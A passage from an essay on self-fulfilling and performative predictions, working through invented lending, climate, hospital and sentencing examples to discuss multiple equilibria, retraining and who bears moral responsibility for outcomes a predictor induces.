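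In both cases most of the influence would come through an institution's decision, and the Wisconsin method could help to measure it. A researcher could compare borrowers just above and just below the score at which the interest rate rises. This would give the combined effect of the label and the higher rate on people near that score. It would not cover applicants whom the lender rejected, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Another difficulty arises in hospitals, where, Fybish and Susnjak suggest, patients who know that a high-risk score brings extra care may exaggerate their symptoms. The score would then change the features as well as the outcome, which Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang assume does not happen.

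### Showing that a predictor changes nothing

Some predictors are probably close to neutral in effect. A label that only repeats what a counsellor already knows may change nothing, as may a score that nobody reads. But whether a particular predictor is close to neutral is a factual question. Establishing that it is requires evidence that rules out effects large enough to matter, not just a failure to detect an effect.

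Measuring how much a predictor changes outcomes can be difficult. In Wisconsin, the confidence interval for the effect of the high-risk label was plus or minus 6.8 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point would take about 46 times as many pupils near the boundary. Four year groups included 1,888 such pupils, so the state would need roughly 185 year groups. The search experiment was easier because the effects were large and each volunteer provided more than 500 clicks on average. Deployers are usually in the best position to run such tests, since they control which scores people see and can keep the records.

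Wisconsin's education department wanted its predictions to change outcomes. It said that they "can lead to critical interventions that prevent students from actually dropping out", so a finding of neutrality would have been of little use to it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues likewise write that a high-risk label ought to be self-negating. If the labels made no difference to who graduated, the system failed at its main purpose, however well it ranked pupils.

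## When several outcomes would each confirm the prediction

The second premise of the argument for neutrality is that the predictor does not choose among outcomes. This is harder to defend when several different forecasts would each come true if published. All of them would be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which outcome people get.

### Lending in one district

Suppose the banks in a district price their loans by a single forecast, p, of the share of borrowers who will default. A higher forecast means a higher interest rate, which more borrowers fail to pay. The default rate that follows is

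g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3q² − 2q³), where q = (p − 0.1)/0.8.

The formula is invented, but its S shape is plausible. About a tenth of borrowers would default however cheap the loan was, and about a tenth would repay however expensive it was, so a small change in the forecast hardly affects the default rate when the forecast is near 10% or 90%. Between those extremes, many borrowers can only just afford their payments, and raising the forecast by one percentage point can raise the default rate by as much as 1.5 points.

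A forecast p comes true if g(p) = p. This is the same as q = 3q² − 2q³, which holds when q is 0, ½ or 1, so forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% each come true.

Suppose the developer retrains by replacing the forecast with the latest default rate. Starting from 45%, the forecasts fall to 42.5%, 38.9%, 33.8%, 27.1%, 19.4%, 13.0% and 10.3%, and settle at 10%. Starting from 55%, they rise to 57.5%, 61.1% and 66.2%, and settle at 90%. A forecast of exactly 50% would not change, so it is performatively stable by definition. But any small departure from it grows by about half each round.

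| Forecast | Defaults per 1,000 loans | Average squared error | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | Returns to 10% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.25 | Moves to 10% or 90% |
| 90% | 900 | 0.09 | Returns to 90% |

With a forecast of 10%, the 100 defaulters each add 0.9² = 0.81 to the total error and the 900 others each add 0.1² = 0.01, which makes 90, or 0.09 per loan. With a forecast of 90%, the 900 defaulters each add 0.01 and the 100 others each add 0.81, so the total is the same. No forecast can do better, because the default rate always stays between 10% and 90%, and in that range the randomness of the outcome alone adds at least 0.09 per loan. Both forecasts are therefore performatively optimal as well as stable.

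A developer who tests for stability will approve either outcome, and so will one who compares all possible forecasts, each on the data it would produce. Both forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, yet the outcomes differ by 800 defaults per 1,000 loans.

If the example were not symmetric, performative risk would favour one outcome, but only because its probability was further from 50%. If the bad outcome were 80% instead of 90%, its error would be 0.16, and performative risk would favour the good outcome, at 10%. If the two outcomes were 20% and 95%, it would favour 95%.

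*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which concerns AI systems that interact with people, calls the danger that deployment will move people to a worse equilibrium "equilibrium selection risk". It treats this risk as separate from the problems of AI systems having the wrong aims or lacking ability.

### What settles the outcome in practice

In the lending example, the starting estimate determines the final one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe retraining as a procedure that begins from an arbitrary model. That arbitrary choice is harmless if every starting point leads to the same estimate, but in this district any start below 50% leads to 10% and any start above it leads to 90%.

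Developers usually get a starting estimate by fitting a model to historical data, and they can choose which years to include. If 45% of borrowers defaulted in ordinary years and 65% in a recession, a model of the ordinary years starts at 45%, while one that gives the recession equal weight starts at 55%. Developers can have good statistical reasons for either choice, but those reasons have nothing to do with whether the district should have 100 defaults or 900.

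The class of models matters too. Take two equally large districts that both respond as above, with current default rates of 30% and 60%. If the model includes the district as a feature, each district gets its own forecast, and retraining takes the first to 10% and the second to 90%. If it leaves the district out, both get the average forecast of 45%, and both end at 10%. (With current rates of 40% and 70%, leaving it out would take both to 90%.)

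Retraining more often only brings this district to the same default rate sooner, but the schedule can affect where the rate settles after an outside shock. Suppose the district has settled at 10% when a factory closes, and defaults jump to 60% for one quarter. A bank that retrains on the latest quarter will forecast 60%, and defaults will go on to rise to 90% even if the factory reopens. A bank that retrains on the last four quarters will forecast 22.5%, and defaults will return to 10%.

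The outcome also depends on how many banks use the forecast. If ten equally large banks all start from a forecast of 55%, the district's default rate ends at 90%. If only one bank uses that forecast and the other nine price their loans as if it were 10%, 10.7% of borrowers default, and the one bank's retrained forecast soon falls to 10% as well. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* likewise lists timing, scale and interface design among the launch details that may determine which equilibrium people reach.

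In close cases, chance decides which outcome occurs. After a forecast of 49%, each borrower has a 48.5% chance of defaulting. In about one in six samples of 1,000 loans, more than half will still default, and the next forecasts are then more likely to rise than to fall. With a larger sample, chance matters less and the starting estimate decides the outcome.

The developer normally controls the starting estimate, the choice of historical data and the class of models, while the deployer controls the retraining schedule and who sees the forecast. Neither controls recessions, factory closures or chance variation in the sample.

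Controlling these things does not mean knowing what they will lead to. The banks see only one point on the curve in each round, so they may not know that 50% is a dividing line, but they can get some warning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, the developer can find the strength of the response from three successive forecasts by dividing the second change by the first. The forecasts of 45%, 42.5% and 38.9% fall by 2.5 points and then by 3.6, a ratio of nearly 1.5. The response in this district is a curve, so the ratio describes only the region around those forecasts, and it could mislead if the economy were changing at the same time. Still, a ratio above 1 is a sign that retraining is magnifying small differences.

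A district that has reached a 90% default rate could easily lower it. If the banks adopted a forecast of 45%, defaults would fall to 42.5% in the next round, and retraining would then bring them down to 10%. But a developer who only fits the data would never forecast 45% where 90% of borrowers default.

The lending example is invented, but users in the search experiment tended to click whichever result came first, which suggests that real predictors can also have several self-confirming outcomes.

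### Describing climate policy as a tragedy

A choice between descriptions may also affect international climate policy. Game theorists often describe the problem of cutting emissions as a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by overusing something they all share. Kopec (2016), in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, gives the example of ten farmers who share a pasture. If each farmer keeps one goat, they earn £10 in total. But whatever the others do, each farmer earns most by keeping ten goats, and if they all do, the total falls to about £0.01. If countries are like the farmers and emissions like the goats, we should expect climate talks to fail.

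International climate negotiations mostly failed for more than two decades. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expressed high confidence that climate change is a tragedy of the commons. Kopec suspects that this model helped cause the failures that seem to confirm it. Even a negotiator who doubts the model will expect other countries to break their promises if she thinks their governments believe it, which gives her a reason to promise less.

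Ortmann and Veit (2023), in *Theory Roulette*, argue that the evidence cannot show whether the tragedy model is the right one. The same record of failure also fits a coordination game called the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is the worst choice. The difference is easiest to see with invented payoffs for one country facing another:

| This country's choice | Tragedy: other cuts | Tragedy: other emits | Coordination: other cuts | Coordination: other emits |
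|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep emitting | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the tragedy, a country gets 1 more from emitting than from cutting, whatever the other country does. In the coordination game, its best choice depends on what it expects the other country to do. If it thinks the other country will cut with probability x, it expects 4x from cutting and 2x + 1 from emitting, so it should cut if x is above one half. If both countries believe a forecast of cooperation, the forecast will therefore come true, and the same holds for a forecast of failure. Ortmann and Veit suggest that the game countries are in depends on how severe they think the danger is. If they fear a collapse of civilisation more than they value an economic advantage over their rivals, they are in the coordination game.

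If countries really are in a tragedy of the commons, they will emit regardless of what they expect each other to do, so a forecast of failure cannot cause them to fail. The tragedy model can be self-fulfilling only if the real situation is closer to a coordination game, or if the model changes what governments want. Kopec thinks the model may also have changed governments' preferences, since they seem to have valued economic output more as it spread. He accepts that policymakers' growing reliance on economics in general also played a part.

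There are good reasons to doubt that the model had much influence. Kopec thinks it probably did, but says that to establish this, researchers would have to interview leaders and negotiators for signs that the model had changed their thinking and then their actions. His own evidence is indirect. He found that publications citing the best-known paper on the tragedy and mentioning climate change had increased about 81-fold since 1992, but this could just reflect the growth of climate research. Ortmann and Veit cite an experiment in which people cooperated much more in a game called the Community Game than in an identical one called the Wall Street Game. But governments have advisers, voters and industries to tell them what their interests are, so a label may matter much less to them than to people in a laboratory.

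The model could also have the opposite effect, since people often use it to argue for binding agreements. Countries reached the Paris Agreement in 2015, while the tragedy model still dominated the literature. Kopec sees this as a possible sign that the prophecy was losing its influence, but it is equally consistent with the model never having had much influence.

### Rules for choosing an outcome

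Suppose a forecaster does know that any one of several forecasts would come true if made. *Performative Paternalism* argues that once a model influences what it describes, scientists can only keep using it, stop making predictions or replace it, and that each of these affects the outcome. A developer who keeps using the model lets the starting estimate determine which forecast comes true.

One possible rule is to choose the outcome closest to what would have happened without a prediction. This would appeal to anyone who thinks forecasters shouldn't change the world. Suppose the banks used to charge everyone the same interest rate, and 40% of borrowers defaulted. The nearest forecast that comes true is 50%, but the banks could keep it only by not retraining. Of the two outcomes where retraining settles, 10% is nearer. If 60% had defaulted, 90% would be nearer.

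The rule makes sense only if somebody knows what would have happened without a prediction, and if that outcome deserves to be protected. If 60% of borrowers defaulted because the banks had overcharged the district for years, staying close to the past would mean raising the default rate by another 30 points. In other cases, such as ranking search results, there is no obvious starting point to stay close to.

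A forecaster could instead choose the outcome that does the least harm. This seems right in the lending example, where hardly anyone would prefer 900 defaults to 100, but the forecaster would need a measure of harm and enough knowledge of the curve to predict both outcomes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* mentions two measures of welfare, everyone's total and the welfare of whoever does worst, which can rank outcomes differently. If one forecast leads to nine people gaining £100 each and one person losing £500, while another leads to all ten gaining £10 each, the first has the better total but the second is better for the worst-off person.

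Ortmann and Veit apply a rule of this kind to climate policy. If the tragedy model is wrong, spreading it might cause an avoidable disaster. If it is right, they expect the disaster to come anyway, though a more hopeful description might delay it. They therefore recommend emphasising other models whether or not the tragedy model is right. They deny that this is wishful thinking, because the evidence does not settle the question and scientists have to choose on some other ground.

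Their argument works only if a hopeful description does no harm when it is wrong, which is doubtful. Countries that wrongly believed they were in a coordination game might rely on trust and neglect the monitoring and penalties that a tragedy of the commons requires.

A forecaster who does not want to rank the outcomes could choose one at random. A lottery is fair when people have equal claims to something they cannot share, but using one assumes there is no good reason to prefer one outcome. In the lending example, tossing a coin to choose between the 10% and 90% default rates would lead to an average of 500 defaults per 1,000 loans, when choosing the lower rate would lead to 100. Farina and Perdomo use random mixtures of models for a different purpose, to guarantee stability, and their guarantee holds whether the mixture settles near 10% or near 90%.

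The last option is to let an accountable body choose. The developer could tell a financial regulator that forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each come true, and the regulator could decide which one the banks should use. *Performative Paternalism* describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. He wants modellers to make choices that don't depend on which outcome they think is desirable, and to leave that judgement to people with a mandate to make it.

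This presupposes that such a body exists and has authority over everyone who matters, which is not the case in climate policy. Kopec points out that no international authority can restrict what each country emits. It also presupposes that the body receives a complete list of outcomes. A developer who had only ever tried forecasts below 50% might not know that 90% was possible, and one who did know could leave it out. The regulator would then be choosing from a list that the developer had already shortened. (Whether forecasters may ever make the choice themselves is a separate moral question.)

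### Settings with only one stable point

A defender of neutrality can reply that many predictors have only one stable point, so their developers make no choice between outcomes. Under the conditions that Perdomo and colleagues set for retraining to converge, weak influence guarantees a single stable point. The lending example has three equilibria only because raising the forecast by one point can raise the default rate by more than one point. If it always raised the rate by less than one point, the curve would cross the diagonal once, and every starting estimate would lead to the same forecast.

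This reply is correct, but a developer who wants to rely on it has to measure more than its own influence. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies several learners that retrain on data they all affect. It uses a matrix, or table of numbers, to record how strongly a change in each learner's model can shift every learner's best response, including its own. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run. If it is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining reaches it from any start. If it is above 1, there is no general guarantee of either. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which no learner using only local information can stop its losses from mounting over a long period.

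Suppose each of the ten banks trains its own model, and defaults depend on the average of the ten forecasts. A bank that raises its forecast by one point adds at most 0.15 points to the default rate, so each bank can truthfully describe its influence as weak. But if all ten banks raise their forecasts by one point, the default rate again rises by up to 1.5 points. The spectral radius is 1.5, and the district has the same three equilibria as before.

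The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If four lenders formed a ring in which each responded only to the next, with a strength of 0.6, the spectral radius would be 0.6. An older test that combines all the influences into one number gives 1.2 for the same ring, so it cannot guarantee a single equilibrium.

Hardt extends the reply to predictors with strong influence. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and calls this part the stable signal. In the simplest version, the rest of the outcome is proportional to the forecast. The developer adds a penalty for large forecasts, a standard technique known as regularisation, so that each round of retraining gives

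next forecast = (s + βf) / (1 + δ),

where f is the current forecast, s the stable signal, β the strength of the influence and δ the size of the penalty. However large a positive β is, a large enough δ makes retraining settle at the same point from every start.

Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes anyway, and each minute in the forecast adds another 1.5 minutes because the platform displays the video more prominently. Without a penalty, a forecast of 10 minutes becomes 25, then 47.5, and keeps growing. With a penalty of δ = 1, the forecast settles at 20 minutes and people watch for 40. With δ = 2, it settles at 6⅔ minutes and people watch for 20. The final forecast no longer depends on the starting estimate, but the developer's choice of penalty affects how long people watch. The forecasts are also too low by a factor of 1 + δ. Hardt shows how to correct for this when the response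 is linear, and the penalised forecasts still rank videos by the stable signal, which may be enough for a platform.

The response in the lending example is curved, so Hardt's proof does not cover it, but a penalty of 0.2 also leaves that district with a single resting point. From any start, the forecast settles at about 8%, and 10% of borrowers default. If the developer had set up the same model to predict repayment instead, the penalty would hold down forecasts of repayment. They would settle at about 8%, and 10% of borrowers would repay. With the same data and the same penalty, the district's default rate would be 10% or 90%, depending on whether the developer had recorded a default as 1 or as 0.

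A stable point may be harmful even when it is the only one and there is no penalty. Suppose the default rate is 0.45 + 0.4p, where p is the forecast probability of default. The default rate responds only weakly to the forecast, and only a forecast of 75% comes true. If the banks instead charged everyone the interest rate that goes with a 10% forecast, 49% would default. The developer could not have chosen a different stable forecast, but the banks chose to price loans by the forecast, which adds 26 percentage points to the default rate.

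The banks could also change which forecast is stable by using forecasts differently. If they raised interest rates less steeply as the forecast rose, and this halved the response to 0.45 + 0.2p, only a forecast of about 56% would come true.

Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Agentic Digital Twins* with a toy model of a navigation service. One setting, from 0 to 1, controls how aggressively the service reroutes drivers. Aggressive rerouting shortens the average journey but makes journey times much less predictable. Burr and colleagues combine the two effects into a single score, which is best at about 0.3. They call this setting performatively stable, though they find it by comparing the scores that different settings would produce, which is the test for optimality. A city that gave more weight to predictable journeys would get a different best setting from the same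 model.

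## Who is morally responsible for an induced outcome

In the lending district, retraining leads to 100 defaults per 1,000 loans or to 900, depending on the starting forecast. A developer who picks the data for that forecast helps cause one of these outcomes, perhaps without knowing that the other was possible. It doesn't follow that she is to blame for the defaults or that she owes the borrowers anything. Causation, blame and obligation are separate questions, and the claim that a predictor "does not answer for" an outcome doesn't distinguish between them.

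### Cause, blame and duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and many discussions of computing rely on his distinctions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A storm can be responsible for a flood in the sense of causing it. A careless driver is responsible for a crash in the sense that others may fairly blame her. A ship's captain is responsible for the passengers' safety, a duty he has before anything goes wrong.

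All three senses of responsibility apply to the hypothetical hospital where 20 more patients died after it began using a survival model to decide who should have radiotherapy. The model's developer helped to cause those deaths, and so did the managers who set the rule and the doctors who followed it. The developer may be blameless if nobody had reason to think that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours most. But if she sees that fewer of these patients survive than her model forecast, and refits it without asking why, she is partly to blame for the next 20 deaths. Even if she was not at fault for the first 20, she has a duty to tell the hospital about the shortfall, because she may be the only person comparing forecasts with results.

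The argument for neutrality rests on the moral premise that a party is not morally responsible for an outcome it does not aim at, choose or carry out. This premise is meant to hold even if the party causes the outcome, so the question is whether it holds for blame and for duties.

The premise is true only in some cases as a claim about blame. The philosopher Heather Douglas, writing about scientists in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, argues that people are responsible for readily foreseeable effects as well as intended ones. Someone who never thinks about plausible side effects is negligent, and someone who recognises them and does nothing is reckless. She considers both blameworthy, though she thinks we blame people most for what they intend.

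A forecaster who knows that her prediction may cause harm is not always reckless. For example, an economist may announce that a bank will probably fail, knowing that the announcement adds to the risk. If she warns the regulator first, and publishes because small depositors would otherwise be the last to find out, she has tried to limit the harm and may be justified in accepting the risk that remains.

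The premise is weakest as a claim about duties. A duty to look for side effects applies before there is any outcome, so it can't depend on whether the forecaster aimed at that outcome. Drivers ought to check their brakes even if they don't intend to hit anyone. People can also have a duty to repair harm that was not their fault. If a storm blows a healthy tree onto a neighbour's fence, many people would expect the tree's owner to help clear it away.

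### When nobody thinks the outcome was their doing

It is harder to hold people responsible for an outcome if they all sincerely believe that they had no influence on it. King and Mertens attribute this belief to process mistakes, in which people treat something they influence as fixed. A credit-scoring company can make this mistake as easily as a lender, if it treats a borrower's riskiness as a fixed fact. If the borrower then defaults because of the interest rate based on the company's score, the company will say that it only made a prediction and the lender will say that he only relied on it, and both may believe what they say.

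King and Mertens use the philosopher Angela Smith's idea of answerability. A person is answerable for an outcome if it makes sense to ask them for reasons that might justify bringing it about. The lender can say that he charged a high rate because he expected a default, but not why he helped to cause the default, because he never thought of himself as doing so.

A process mistake can leave nobody answerable even if there is only one predictor and one user, and an investigator has documented everything they did. This differs from the ordinary problem of many hands, in which, as *The Problem of Many Hands* describes it, so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to identify who should make amends. The district's ten banks have that problem, since each bank's forecast has only a small effect on the default rate. An investigator could make progress on it by working out how much each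 bank contributed.

A process mistake differs from the "responsibility gap" that the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) describes for automated decisions. That gap arises when software takes over a decision from a person, and neither its developers nor the institution using it is clearly responsible. After a process mistake, a loan officer may have made every decision herself and still not see a borrower's default as something she influenced.

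People who understand their influence are easier to hold to account. When a poor prognosis leads doctors to withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, they know the patient will die as a result and can give their reasons. A forecaster may also understand her influence but hide it. King and Mertens say that critics can accuse her of "agency laundering" if she deliberately brings about an outcome and then denies any part in it.

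Separating the people who make predictions from those who use them makes process mistakes more likely. King and Mertens criticise a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends this separation. Its example is a large industrial company that kept running short of staff. Analysts and programmers built models from data on holidays, absences and labour contracts, and gave managers a simple display of how many workers they would need and how to respond.

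Suppose the managers respond to a forecast shortage by cancelling leave, and some exhausted workers then call in sick. The analysts see more absences but don't know about the cancelled leave. The managers know about the leave but may not know that the model learns from absences. The two groups could discover the problem by sharing what they know, but neither can do it alone. King and Mertens therefore recommend closer coordination, with somebody responsible for watching the whole process.

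King and Mertens add that a process mistake can also occur after the results come in. Captain Deployment makes one if she trusts the hotspot software more after her own patrols make its forecasts come true, and the data scientists make another if they retrain the software on her records. She could avoid her mistake by asking why the forecasts keep coming true, but it is mainly up to the data scientists to avoid theirs.

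King and Mertens think it may not be entirely reasonable to ask people who made a process mistake to justify the outcome. They compare this to implicit bias, which people may not be fully accountable for but can still try to become more aware of. This view may be too lenient towards professionals. Even if a credit-scoring company cannot explain why it caused a default, critics can ask why it assumed that interest rates have no effect on repayment. The company can answer that question, and not having considered it is a poor excuse for a business that sells predictions to lenders.

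### How a risk score could produce the crime it predicts

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen illustrate the problem with an invented defendant, Terrell, who is 18 and has no criminal record. Police arrest him for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. A risk tool gives him a high score for reoffending, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to the maximum of five years in prison. A cellmate blackmails Terrell, who joins a gang for protection and agrees to do jobs for it in return. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who is said to owe the gang money.

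The tool predicted that Terrell would reoffend, and he did. If the judge had ignored the score, Terrell might have received probation and never met the gang. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that this could happen, because scores can affect sentences and prison can make people more likely to reoffend. They don't claim to have found a real case.

There is good evidence that risk scores can affect sentences. Presentence reports in the United States commonly include these scores, and several states tell judges they may consider risk. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge mentioned the defendant's COMPAS assessment when ruling out probation.

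The second link is less certain. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than otherwise similar people who received suspended sentences or community service. Other studies found similar effects from short jail stays before trial. Prison can break up families, worsen mental health, make it harder to find work or housing, and introduce young offenders to more experienced criminals. But judges may send someone to prison because of warning signs missing from the records researchers use, which would make prison look more harmful than it is. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't discuss studies with contrary results. Prison also prevents some crimes while people are inside, so more reoffending after release does not show that a sentence increased crime overall.

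If prison does make reoffending more likely, a tool can learn old prejudices as if they were facts about defendants. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine judges from the 1950s to the 1980s who wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than women in the same circumstances. So they send more men to prison, and prison makes those men more likely to reoffend. A developer who studies the records in the 2000s correctly finds that being male predicts reoffending.

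To show how a developer might detect this, they compare two causal diagrams. In the first, blue hair affects reoffending only through prison, because judges imprison people who have it. In the second, membership of a white supremacist terrorist organisation affects reoffending directly. Members are also more likely to own guns and to know other violent people, which affects reoffending too. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen assume that prison has no further effect on members, whose risk of reoffending is already as high as it can be.

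Invented figures show the difference:

| Defendants | Share sent to prison | Reoffend after prison | Reoffend after probation | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Neither blue hair nor membership | 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Members of the organisation | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the developer compares people who received the same sentence, membership still makes a difference but blue hair does not, even though blue hair looks like a risk factor worth 18 percentage points in the last column. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call the influence of membership "prediction-independent" and that of blue hair "prediction-dependent", because the influence of blue hair works through the decision that a prediction guides.

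Comparing people who received the same sentence is a crude method and can mislead. Suppose half of the defendants with blue hair, and half of those without, seem dangerous in court in a way that no record captures. After prison, 80% of the dangerous-seeming defendants reoffend, compared with 60% of the others. If judges imprison everyone who either has blue hair or seems dangerous, 70% of blue-haired prisoners will reoffend, compared with 80% of the other prisoners, all of whom seemed dangerous. A developer who compared only prisoners would wrongly conclude that blue hair made people less likely to reoffend.

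Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no existing tool that separates the two kinds of influence. The company behind COMPAS says an earlier British scale strongly influenced the tool's development. The statisticians who built that scale stated that it ignored any effect of the sentence on reconviction. The company doesn't say whether COMPAS accounts for this effect.

### What developers and users owe defendants

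Khosrowi and van Basshuysen base the duties they propose on an ideal they call "explainability-in-context". Most work on explaining algorithms focuses on which facts a model uses and how heavily it weights them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also want developers and users to understand how the model affects people through the institution around it, from the data used to build it to the judge's decision and the defendant's later life.

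Developers would have to build tools that forecast reoffending separately for each possible sentence, and would be accountable for harm that results if they don't. With the figures above, a judge would learn that a blue-haired defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending after prison and 30% after probation. Judges would have a duty to consider what this difference means for the sentence, and defence lawyers could use it to challenge a harsh sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers and users are currently violating these duties.

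They are less clear about what a score should contain. They first write that only prediction-independent causes should influence a risk assessment, which would exclude the effects of prison. Later they ask for forecasts that show the judge those effects. The second proposal seems better, since a judge deciding whether to send someone to prison needs to know what prison is likely to do.

They consider the objection that scores can also do good. A low score might keep a defendant out of prison, and so prevent the crimes that prison would have led to. They reply that their ideal requires people to understand a tool's effects, not to remove them. Which effects are acceptable depends on what the criminal justice system is for, and they leave that question to a wider debate.

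Another objection is that if developers have to learn so much about the effects of their tools, they may stop making them, and courts would lose the benefits. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they are not calling for a moratorium, and that courts may use a tool before its developer has met the full standard, provided that people make sincere efforts to reach it. This makes the proposal more practical but also much weaker. A company could spend years promising to study the effects of its scores while judges kept using them, and defendants would bear the harm from the delay.

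Judges also make predictions without any tool. A judge who privately thinks a defendant is dangerous may impose a harsh sentence that makes the belief come true, so banning risk tools would not end self-fulfilling predictions in court. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen add that people can at least examine a tool's effects, whereas a judge's private reasoning is hard to scrutinise. This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not help a developer who has never examined those effects. A widely used tool may also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, while individual judges' mistakes are likely to vary more.

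### Responsibility for influence

Unlike a court's risk score, which has a known user, a published forecast may reach millions of people its author never meets. For such cases, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen proposes in *Performative Power in Science* that scientists should answer for the quality of what they publish and try to anticipate and avoid seriously harmful effects. He would spread responsibility for how much influence their work gains more widely, among universities, journals, the press, political institutions and others.

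His reason is that a prediction's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and whether it matters to them. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has little effect if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they all believe it. Scientists control only some of these factors. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, epidemiologists could hardly have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts.

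Van Basshuysen objects to influence only when it is out of proportion to the quality of the work. He calls it a "monopoly" when a single poor prediction or finding becomes very influential, and a "tyranny of the majority" when many similar ones do so together.

Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of national income to shrinking economies. Politicians used it to justify cuts in public spending after the financial crisis. Other economists reported similar results, which probably added to its influence. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws that cast serious doubt on the finding. On van Basshuysen's division, Reinhart and Rogoff are responsible for the spreadsheet error, while journals, journalists and governments share responsibility for how far people relied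 on the finding. The case is a better example of an influential but flawed finding than of a self-fulfilling one, because spending cuts alone would not make the 90% threshold real.

The division is hard to apply. Some scientists have more influence because their work is better, and giving every view equal weight would distort the evidence, for instance on whether people are warming the climate. Van Basshuysen suggests that influence should depend on merit and not on social position, but admits that it is hard to say when influence is excessive. The two responsibilities also overlap. The economist Diane Coyle observes that economists get more public attention for confident, extreme statements than for careful ones. A scientist who makes such statements to gain influence is partly responsible for that influence.

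Van Basshuysen's leniency towards scientists does not extend easily to companies that sell predictions. An epidemiologist may become influential without trying, but a credit-scoring company markets its scores to as many lenders as it can.

Accurate predictions can also do harm. In the lending district, a forecast of 90% would be exactly right, so its influence would seem proportionate to its quality, even though a forecast of 10% would also have come true. Van Basshuysen acknowledges that matching the outcome may not be a strict enough test of quality. Until there is a better test, the duty to avoid seriously harmful effects has to cover such cases.

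### The best defences

The forecaster's best excuse is often that she could not have foreseen the effect. This can clear her of all blame, but she can usually use it only once, because the first bad result gives her something to investigate. Her duty to look for an effect also doesn't depend on foreseeing its size. A lender may not know how many defaults an extra percentage point of interest will cause, but he knows that expensive loans are harder to repay. The excuse is stronger when the effect is too small for a single hospital to be expected to detect.

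Another defence is that somebody else made a free choice after the forecast. Terrell pulled the trigger, and he is more to blame for the killing than anyone else. But a judge who sent him to prison for no good reason, or a developer who ignored the effects of prison, could also be partly to blame. That would not make Terrell less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

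The defence depends on who made the choice and what they knew. A depositor who reads a bank forecast can decide whether to act on it, but Terrell had no say in whether the judge used his score, and borrowers usually have no say in how lenders use theirs. If a developer never told a judge that prison could raise the risk, it can hardly use the judge's informed choice as an excuse.

Researchers who only develop the theory have a better claim to this defence. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) states that any effect of its mathematical work on society would be indirect, through the people who use it to design and deploy systems. Those people make many informed choices before a theorem contributes to a job seeker losing a training place. The paper also warns that a system with a strong influence on the world may undermine its own ability to predict it, and recommends careful monitoring. A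 company that supplies scores to a particular court is much closer to the outcome and knows what the court will use them for.

The last defence is that the forecaster had no realistic alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes no sense to blame someone for an event she could not have avoided by acting differently. In the district where only a forecast of 75% comes true, this defence is stronger for the developer than for the banks, which could have charged everyone a lower interest rate. It does not protect the developer if she knew about that alternative and kept quiet.

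Withholding a forecast may not prevent its effects either, because someone else may work out the same figure and publish it. *Performative Power in Science* also cites Ortmann's argument that scientists often cannot avoid making choices that affect other people's well-being. If every option has effects, a scientist is not at fault merely because her choice has them. It is still fair to ask why she chose that option and whether she considered the people it would hurt.

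### Who controls what

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictors which influence outcomes create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, and that researchers who study the fairness of algorithms have so far given these responsibilities little attention. A sensible way to allocate them is by what each party can control and find out.

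This places a heavy burden on deployers, who decide what happens to a person with a given score. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) also emphasises that deployers are closer to real-world conditions than the companies that supply the models, and should evaluate the models rigorously. A proposal from the Knight First Amendment Institute, an American research and legal organisation, would have deployers assess and reduce the risks of particular uses. It also recommends that regulators rely less on companies to do this voluntarily, which matters because a deployer may prefer not to know the risks.

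The table leaves out borrowers, patients and defendants, because they usually control very little of the process.

| Party | What it controls | What it can best find out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model predicts, the training data and the starting forecast | Whether a factor predicts the outcome only because of past decisions | Test for such factors and warn deployers about likely effects |
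| Deployer, such as a court system, bank or hospital | Who sees the forecasts, what follows from a given score and, often, when to retrain | Whether outcomes differ with and without the predictor | Measure the difference, keep old forecasts and make someone responsible for the whole process |
| User, such as a judge, loan officer or doctor | The decision about one person, unless software makes it | Circumstances that the model leaves out | Consider how the decision itself will affect the outcome |
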